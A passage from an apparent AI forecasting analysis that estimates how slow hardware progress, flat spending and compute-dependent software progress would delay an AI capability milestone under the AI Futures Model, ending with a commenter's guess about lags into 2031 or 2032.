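| Proportional to growth in computing power | 4.0 | 5.0 | 12 | 29 |

Slow hardware progress, meaning a doubling time of 4.1 years, delays the milestone by at most a year if spending keeps rising, and by about a year if spending is flat but software progresses independently. The delay grows to 17 years only if spending is flat and software progress depends entirely on growth in computing power.

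The truth probably lies between the two rows. Researchers could respond to a shortage of computing power by choosing experiments more carefully, and the AI Futures Model includes several other sources of progress. But Gundlach and colleagues found that the Transformer's advantage grows with scale, which suggests that software progress depends partly on computing power. One commenter on Nesov's essay guessed that if companies stopped adding chips and staff, the rate of algorithmic progress would take two or three years to halve. On that view, a sharp slowdown in the growth of computing power by 2029 would not become obvious in AI capabilities until 2031 or 2032.
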